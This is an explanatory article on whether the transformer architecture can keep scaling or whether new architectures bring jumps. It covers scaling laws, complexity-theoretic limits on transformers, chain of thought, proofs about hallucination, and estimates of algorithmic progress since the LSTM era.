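# Can one AI architecture keep scaling in intelligence, or do new architectures bring sudden jumps?

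## The question and the terms it uses

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Nearly all of them are based on one architecture, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. An architecture is the fixed plan of a network, which sets the operations it performs, their order, and how information flows between its parts. One view holds that transformers will keep getting more intelligent as developers add computing power and data. The rival view holds that the transformer has limits, that progress comes in steps when new architectures arrive, and that the next step could produce systems unlike today's.

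### How a network learns to predict text

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as lists of numbers, and successive layers of multiplication and addition turn them into a prediction. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent compares the prediction with the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the right answer is whatever came next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

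Loss is the average size of a model's error on unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is its error on that token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the average of these errors over every token in the test text. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

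Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at six operations per parameter per token. Two are for running the network forward, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and about four are for calculating the corrections to the parameters. Chinchilla, the model from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

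*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) argues that skill at guessing the next word should amount to intelligence, which is far from obvious. It traces what a model learns as its loss falls. The model learns letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. These are easy to learn and reduce the loss a lot, while what remains is rare and hard. A model that guessed at random between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle would do worse than a perfect one by less than 0.02 bits per character (bits are the same error with logarithms to base 2), and keeping track of who is still alive in a story lowers the loss by even less. So the abilities people would call reasoning account for only the last small reductions in loss. Gwern also admits that the argument "feels too much like a magic trick". A low enough loss would require intelligence, but the argument doesn't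 guarantee that a real network, trained on the text that exists, will ever reach it.

### From text to the next token

Suppose a transformer has the words "I really like" and must continue.

1. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself takes no account of order.
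2. Attention lets each position draw on the earlier ones. The network computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at "like" with the keys of "I", "really" and "like" itself, and divides each product by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Several such "heads" run side by side (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own parameters.
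3. A small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.
4. The network adds the result of each operation to what was there before, and the next layer repeats attention and feed-forward with new parameters.
5. From the last vector at "like" the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, say "chocolate", appends it to the text, and the whole procedure starts again.

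A recurrent network, the standard design before 2017, keeps a fixed-size memory called a hidden state. At each token it computes a new state from the previous state and the new input. By the time it reaches "like", any information it still has about "I" must have survived two updates of that memory. Over a text of n tokens, information may have to pass through n steps, whereas attention needs one. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process all its positions at once, while a recurrent network has to finish token 500 before it starts token 501. Both produce new text one token at a time. The transformer's disadvantage is that its work grows as the square of the text's length, because attention compares every position with every other.

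### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grew. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its usual form for compute is

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains no matter how much compute is used. The constant k sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues left out E and put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, though they noted that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues included E, in a version of the formula that treats parameters and data separately, and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability in people's writing that no model can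 remove. On their reading, a better architecture can approach E with less compute but cannot get below it.

In this invented example of the formula, E = 1, k = 2 and a = 0.1, and compute is measured in multiples of a starting budget. The table compares this "old" architecture with two imaginary replacements, one with a lower k (1.59) and one with a larger exponent a (0.15).

| Compute (invented units) | Old architecture | Lower k | Steeper a |
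|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

With the old architecture, each thousandfold increase in compute halves the distance to the floor. Lowering k has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten, at every budget (researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain). The steeper exponent gives no gain at the start, about a 32-fold gain at a budget of 1,000, and more after that, so anyone who tested it only on small models would have discarded it.

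*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, classes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can change from one regime to another, so extrapolating from them is always uncertain. Abilities also don't improve at a fixed rate as loss falls. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, and its models began resolving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. That drop raises the probability of the typical correct token from roughly 37% to 47%, a change that few people would expect to accompany such a large gain in ability.

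### What counts as architecture

A finished AI product's abilities come from more than its architecture. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets the model apply it. Microsoft AI (2026) makes a similar division for its model MAI-Thinking-1. It lists gradual improvements to architecture and data under pretraining and treats reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, as a separate framework.

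Sometimes the source of an improvement is easy to identify. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Both were transformers, and the improvement came from how the team divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's proportions hardly affect its loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. That result covers variations within one architecture, so it doesn't show that the choice of architecture is unimportant.

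Mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify. They replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many alternatives, the "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameter count can then grow enormously while the computation per token stays modest; the Switch Transformer of 2021 had 1.7 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably discuss these models under improved architectures, because the operations applied to a token now depend on the token. But the models still use attention, and everyone still calls them transformers. Nor is the idea specific to transformers, since Vaswani and colleagues listed a mixture-of-experts system among the translation models that theirs outscored. A 2025 note added to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes the best mixture-of-experts models of that year as "scarcely recognizable" as relatives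 of the Switch Transformer. Whether the field has used one architecture since 2017 or half a dozen depends on how much a model can change before it counts as a new architecture.

Whether a reasoning model counts as a new architecture depends on the definition. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, when a research project trained pretrained models to form their own chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. If architecture means the fixed plan of the network, a reasoning model is an old architecture with new training. But each step the model writes becomes input for the next, so the system performs a much longer chain of computation than a model that answers at once, and information travels through it by a route that such a model does not use. Someone who defines architecture by how information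 flows through the running system could fairly call that a new design.

Gains from reasoning and other training after pretraining support the first view if they count as scaling up the transformer, but they are evidence that progress needs inventions if they count as a new method. The Rupture Brief reports figures from Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 share a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Outsiders cannot tell how much 15 points on a private index means, but the gap opened after pretraining, where the scaling law for loss cannot measure it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes more broadly that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning.

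### Three senses of "jump"

People who argue over whether AI will "jump" often mean different things by the word. A jump in performance is a sudden departure from the earlier trend in some measured score. How large the departure must be to count as a discontinuity is a question for the history of technology. A jump in design is a break in how the system works. A jump in kind means that the new system can do, or fail at, things that require us to describe it differently from its predecessors.

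Performance can jump without a change in architecture. In the invented example, a developer who raised compute a thousandfold in one year instead of ten would see the loss drop from 3.00 to 2.00 within that year. Real data may show something similar. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's published losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. A plot of loss against date cannot show whether bigger training runs or better designs caused the change, so Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute in place of date.

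A large change in design can leave performance unchanged. The imaginary architecture with the steeper exponent scores the same as the old one at the smallest budget. The transformer dropped recurrence altogether, but at its debut it scored only somewhat better than earlier systems. On English-to-German translation it reached 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs to 100, against 26.4 for the best earlier combination of models. It also took much less computation to train.

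GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is the standard example of a jump in kind without the other two. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and used what Gwern called an obsolete architecture from 2018. Its loss was about what the earlier curve predicted. But GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that GPT-2 had barely shown. Gwern remarked that the standard language benchmarks barely reflected this ability.

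### The two positions

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay, is the classic statement of the argument for continued scaling. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that building in human knowledge always helped in the short run but then plateaued, while general methods kept improving as computation became cheaper. Chess researchers built in human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search and self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation overtook methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

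Sutton's essay, however, defends search and learning, not a particular architecture. In his account of speech recognition, statistical models replaced handcrafted ones and deep learning then took the change further, so the winning method was itself replaced. Someone who favors new architectures can therefore cite the essay too, provided the new architecture is more general and uses computation better than the old one.

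Gwern went further in 2020 and applied the lesson to architectures that already exist. The "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture such as attention, they can train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern also argues that the choice of architecture matters less than it seems, since transformers mostly improve efficiency and recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a recent version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

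The opposing position has no founding text of the same standing. Gwern raised it as a doubt, suggesting that abstraction may require an entirely different architecture and that existing models may level off however large they grow. The same essay attributes a milder form, the "weak scaling hypothesis", to DeepMind. This hypothesis holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, using the mammalian brain as a guide, but that each piece will scale once they have it.

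*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that a model that has taken in the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still reasons poorly is not generalizing, and that more scaling will not fix this. A child who is told that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately understands the night sky differently, but the Skeptic says gradient descent cannot learn this way because it works by many small adjustments. The Believer answers that the loss has fallen as predicted through millionfold increases in compute, and asks why there would be a hard ceiling between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

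Later progress has supported the Believer's view of reasoning. By September 2026, Pachocki could describe reasoning models as carrying out research projects. The complaint about slow learning has held up better, because it concerns how much experience a system needs, and a higher score does not show that a system needs less. Patel's Skeptic doubted that scaling would suffice, but also had little faith that a new architecture would solve the shortage of data. In the Skeptic's view, it would have to improve on the transformer by more than the transformer had improved on the LSTM, the standard recurrent network, and that earlier step had taken over 20 years.

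The strongest argument for a new architecture may come from the scaling law. If each halving of the remaining error takes a thousand times the compute, the next halving will eventually be unaffordable, and further progress will require an architecture that reaches lower error with the same compute. A scaling enthusiast can accept this and still reply that models might surpass their makers before then.

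The two positions are compatible. The strong scaling hypothesis applies only once someone has found a scalable architecture, so it presupposes at least one discovery, and a new architecture would be worth little until someone scaled it. The dispute is over whether scaling or new architectures account for most of the progress, and whether a change of architecture produces a sudden jump or just continues the existing trend. Gwern judged in 2022 that deep learning had improved almost entirely through hardware and better use of hardware. This doesn't settle the dispute in favor of scaling, because the transformer, a new architecture, can fairly be described as a better use of hardware.

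## What proofs say about the limits of transformers

Only a mathematical proof could establish a limit that applies to transformers nobody has built yet. Several such proofs exist, and the best known start from the number of sequential steps the network can take.

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer with 100 layers sends every token through all 100, whether the task is to name the capital of France or to find a ball after a thousand swaps. A longer text gives attention more pairs of tokens to compare, but those comparisons happen in parallel within each layer, so the number of steps that must run one after another doesn't grow.

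Complexity theorists model this kind of computation with circuits, networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1, so a single gate can compute the majority of a million bits. Circuits with the same limits but only AND, OR and NOT gates define a smaller class, AC0, which provably doesn't include the majority problem.

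*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers of bounded precision can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of tokens. For a million tokens the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits of real models. The proof converts the network into a circuit. Each calculation within a layer becomes a small circuit of constant depth, with threshold gates to add up the n numbers in an attention average. The number of layers is also constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable had assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond what is practical, so adding a few bits per number will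 not remove it.

Researchers believe that many ordinary problems lie outside TC0. Examples are simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states), deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, and solving a system of linear equations. But nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Hardly any complexity theorists expect the two to be equal, but the limit on transformers depends on that expectation being right.

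### Swaps among five objects

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a simple example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. Balls A, B, C, D and E start in boxes 1 to 5, and the problem is to find their final order from a written list of swaps. After "swap 1 and 3" the order is C B A D E. After "swap 3 and 5" it is C B E D A, and after "swap 4 and 2" it is C D E B A, so ball E is in box 3. A person reading the list needs to remember only the current arrangement, one of 120, and update it after each swap.

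Many people working together could finish sooner. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so one person could combine swaps 1 and 2 while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on. They could then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than a network of fixed depth has layers.

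Some problems of this type have a shortcut. The final position of a light switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and threshold gates can count flips at constant depth. A more complicated shortcut works for rearrangements of up to four objects, but nobody knows one for five. The five-object problem is complete for a class called NC1, so a constant-depth solution to it would yield one for every problem in NC1. The standard conjecture is that this is impossible. The same structure appears in computer code that swaps variables, in stories about people trading coins, and in chess when the record gives only the starting and target square of each move. Ordinary chess notation also names the piece, which may make the tracking easier, so the difficulty can depend on how the problem is written.

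Merrill and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. For sequences of up to about 20 rearrangements, they recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, while a simple recurrent network needed one layer at every length.

But the depth transformers need grows slowly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough for this kind of tracking and for finding paths in graphs. Each doubling of the text therefore requires only a fixed number of extra layers. If that number were four (an invented figure), 80 layers would be enough for a million swaps. A deep model might never reach this limit on texts of realistic length, if it learns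 the efficient solution in training.

### What written steps add

The 2022 proof covers a network that answers as soon as it has read the input. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, which is how chain of thought works. In the ball example, the model can write out the new arrangement after each swap. Each step then requires only the last arrangement and one swap, which a shallow network can handle, and the number of sequential steps grows as the model writes more tokens.

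How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the relationship:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not paths in directed graphs, under standard conjectures |
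| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the five balls, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work showed that a transformer taking a logarithmic number of steps stays within TC0. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved this for ordinary softmax attention in 2026.

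A Turing machine reads and overwrites symbols on a long tape. A transformer can't overwrite its earlier tokens, so in these proofs each token it writes records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current tape position, the network adds up all the past moves, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. Merrill and Sabharwal's version needs a slightly idealized transformer, in which attention spreads evenly over the best-matching tokens, no token attends to itself, and vectors are rescaled more flexibly than usual before each operation.

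These results show that a transformer of fixed depth can represent any procedure that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time, given enough written steps. This answers the simplest objection to transformers, that fixed depth prevents them from reasoning through a long problem. A successor running on ordinary computers might need less compute for such procedures or learn them more easily, but it couldn't solve any polynomial-time problem that transformers can't already solve in principle.

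Writing out steps can require a lot of computation, because every written token takes another full pass through the network. For a list of a thousand swaps, a transformer needs about a thousand extra tokens, whereas a recurrent network would have the answer when it finished reading. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably intractable in practice.

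### Other architectures with the same limit

State-space models look like a way around the problem. Like recurrent networks, they carry a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

Here h is the memory, x is the new token's vector, and A and B are matrices. Because the rule applies no nonlinear function between updates, it can be rewritten as a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens, which hardware can compute in parallel. This makes the models fast to train, but it also limits them. In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix A is the same at every step, and in its successor Mamba, A has nonzero entries only on the diagonal. Merrill and colleagues proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute products of such matrices, so both models lie in TC0, as the transformer does. In the experiment with five objects, both also needed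 more layers for longer sequences.

Merrill and colleagues found two changes that lift the limit. The first applies a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the model into a recurrent network that is hard to train in parallel. The second lets the matrix A depend fully on the current token. Hardware can still combine these matrices in pairs, as with the swaps, and a one-layer model of this kind learned the task at every length tested. They left open whether the second change would work in a large language model.

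The TC0 limit also applies to some other architectures. Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar restrictions, which they called the parallelism tradeoff. The recurrent networks that the transformer replaced don't have this limit. An architecture that removed it by returning to strictly sequential updates would lose much of the parallel training that made large transformers affordable.

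### Loops and hidden reasoning

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output vectors back in as input. Other latent-reasoning models, which reason in hidden vectors without writing each step as text, feed the last vector back in place of a written token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares both designs with chain of thought by representing a task as a graph of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. Chain of thought does one calculation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. Each loop does every calculation whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops grows only with the graph's depth.

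For the swaps, that means about log n loops, compared with about n written steps. More generally, Xu and Sato prove that (log n)^k loops can solve exactly the problems in TCk, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows as (log n)^k. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in the next class down, so loops are strictly more powerful than an equal number of steps if the two classes differ, as theorists expect. In their experiments, a looped model combined 64 rearrangements perfectly with six loops and failed with four, while chain of thought needed 32 steps and failed with 16. The advantage was less clear for edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another, where eight loops reached 90.7% accuracy and 64 written steps reached 94.8%.

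The comparison is by number of steps, but each loop does far more arithmetic than a written step because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar. Their theorems also allow the vectors to grow with the problem and the model to differ for each input length. Chain of thought has its own advantage, because a model that picks its written tokens at random can run randomized algorithms, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has by sampling. Hidden loops are deterministic, so under another standard conjecture they can't approximate some counting problems that chain of thought can.

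*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that looped designs have begun to scale to general language modeling. These designs keep attention, the feed-forward networks and the usual training, so removing the transformer's fixed depth would take only a fairly small change.

### Composing two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. A prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n women, and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" A single attention layer has H heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. The theorem holds that the layer can't answer such questions reliably when

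H(d + 1)p < n log n

The proof involves three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log n bits. An attention layer can't carry that much information. Each head outputs one sum over the tokens divided by another, and the professions contribute only d numbers to the first sum and one to the second.

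A layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits passes on 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 14,400 people. With 20,000 people, it guarantees that the layer answers at least 10% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists.

Real models have many layers, however, and two are enough for this task, because one can find that John's mother is Helen and the next can look up Helen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for multiple layers. They also point out that the argument applies to a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. A single layer fails because the last token has not yet received any information about Einstein. Every practical transformer passes that information along in its early layers.

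Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to L layers using a chain of L functions, which the prompt lists in an unhelpful order. This is a considerable mathematical achievement, but the tasks are enormous. Even for two layers with one head and one-bit numbers, the paper's definitions imply a prompt of more than 10^80 tokens. Transformers may start to fail at much shorter prompts, but the proof doesn't show where.

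The single-layer limit arises wherever a long table has to pass through a narrow channel, so it also applies to other architectures. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a version for one-layer state-space models. A recurrent network is arguably even more limited, since it has to fit both lists into its fixed memory before it reads the question.

### The quadratic cost of attention

The number of comparisons in attention grows quadratically with the length of the text, reaching about half a trillion for a million tokens. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that no algorithm can compute attention, even approximately, in substantially less than quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Roughly, that hypothesis is the conjecture that no general method for solving logic puzzles is significantly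 faster than trying every combination of true and false.

There are exceptions, but they don't help much. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gives a method that takes time roughly proportional to n^(2 − 1/d) when each head uses vectors of a fixed length d. With d = 128 and a million tokens, this saves a factor of about 1.1, before overheads. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) extends the lower bounds from a single attention operation to whole transformers.

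An architecture without attention can run in less than quadratic time, but then it can't do some tasks. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proves, under similar conjectures, that some tasks involving document similarity take quadratic time by any method. A transformer with one layer and one head can do these tasks, but any architecture that runs in subquadratic time must fail on large enough cases. Most reading doesn't require comparing everything with everything, and only experiments can show how often the missing comparisons matter.

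### Proofs about hallucination

Peng and colleagues suggested that the limit they proved is one root cause of hallucination, a model's production of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found a cause that does not depend on the transformer architecture. They consider a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in text. Such a model must produce falsehoods about facts that no rule predicts, such as birthdays, even if every statement in its training data is true.

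Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to give these unfamiliar birthdays about that much probability, but it can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

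Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. With s = 0.2, w = 364, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%.

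Kalai and colleagues' more general argument starts by using a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid, according to whether it gives them more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier, so it will sometimes write false statements that it can't recognize as false. The argument uses only the probabilities that the model assigns. Any architecture trained to match the distribution of text will inherit the problem, because standard training pushes towards calibration. If scaling the probabilities of likely statements up or down would reduce the loss, training can still improve the model.

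Architecture does matter for other errors. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A network that processes the whole sentence can use "She" to choose correctly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" over ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while its reasoning counterpart R1 spelled the word out and reliably counted one. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to books that the training data mentions many times, and they suggest that other architectures might reduce those errors.

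The 2023 paper proves less than its title suggests, since hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models. A program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Training after pretraining can also move a model away from calibration, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models works against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains. They propose penalizing wrong answers, which requires no new architecture.

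### What a network can represent and what it learns

Most of these theorems are about what a transformer could compute on the hardest inputs under some setting of its parameters. In 2020 Hahn proved that transformers with a restricted form of attention can't tell whether a long text contains an even number of negations. Peng and colleagues report that this limit applies only to unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have shown transformers that do the task reliably for all practical purposes. A model can fail on some very long inputs and still be right about nearly everything people ask it. People can't track a million swaps in their heads either, but they could use paper or a short program, and a model that can write and run code could use a program too.

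Trained transformers can also do worse than the proofs allow. Merrill and colleagues tested their networks on a second set of 60 rearrangements, for which constant-depth circuits exist, and the transformers still needed more layers as the sequences grew. Either transformers can't represent those circuits or gradient descent doesn't find them, but the experiment doesn't show which. The same doubt applies to the optimistic results. The proof that chain of thought lets transformers solve every problem in P shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that pretraining or reinforcement learning will find them.

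Kolaitis and Sengupta see connecting the field's theorems to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge. The results on depth and chain of thought also don't cover how much data training requires, so they don't bear on the complaint of Patel's Skeptic that transformers learn too slowly from experience.

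## What changed when transformers replaced recurrent networks

Researchers have measured the switch from LSTMs to transformers after 2017 better than any other change of architecture. They mostly use compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 300 units of compute to reach a given loss and a transformer needs 10, the transformer's gain at that loss is 30.

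The unit lets researchers compare the gains from a new architecture, a cleaner dataset and a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) on one scale. Quoting the gain as a single number, as people tend to do, makes sense only if the two scaling curves have the same exponent.

### When the gain grows with compute

Suppose the old architecture reaches a loss of E + kC^(−a) with compute C, and the new one reaches E + mD^(−b) with compute D. The floor E is the same for both. The two perform equally well when kC^(−a) = mD^(−b), and solving for D gives the gain:

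C/D = (k/m)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is C^0, which is 1, so the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger than a, the last term grows with C, so the gain has no upper limit. The table shows the gain for the earlier invented example, in which the old architecture has k = 2 and a = 0.1, and adds a third successor.

| Old architecture's compute (invented units) | Gain with m = 1.59, b = 0.1 | Gain with m = 2, b = 0.15 | Gain with m = 2.83, b = 0.15 |
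|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The successor in the last column starts out ten times worse than the old architecture, matches it at 1,000 units and is ten times better at a million. Real architectures can cross over like this. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) class the transformer as a "compute-dependent" advance because earlier work found that LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

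The gain also depends on whether the budget is for the old architecture or the new one. With m = 2 and b = 0.15, the new architecture needs 100 units to match what the old one achieves with 1,000, a gain of 10. But a developer who uses 1,000 units on the new architecture gets a result that would have taken about 32,000 on the old one, and can just as truthfully report a gain of 32.

### The historical record

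*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates progress from the published scores of 231 language models on two standard bodies of text. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and a little under half are transformers. The paper fits a scaling law in which every parameter and every training token becomes more effective by a constant percentage each year. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

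Applying that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, a figure that later papers repeatedly cite. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even by this estimate, scaling contributed more than better methods did.

In the analysis, the transformer's contribution was fairly modest. It lowered the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

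However, much of this answer follows from the formula's assumptions. In the formula, transformers have the same proportional advantage at every size, and all other progress depends on the date. If the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows as developers spend more. Because they spent more every year, that growth would appear in the fit as yearly progress. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well as the preferred one. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether progress came from steady invention or from one invention whose benefit kept growing.

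Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. A developer with better methods may choose to train on more data, or on less because it can outperform its rivals anyway, and either choice biases the fit. The exponent for data is about 0.04 in the historical fit but about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, which suggests such a bias. A first-pass correction would make progress nine times slower, lengthening the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill does not commit to that figure, and the bias could run the other way. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the formula returned 16.5% under one assumption about developers' choices and 93% under the opposite one.

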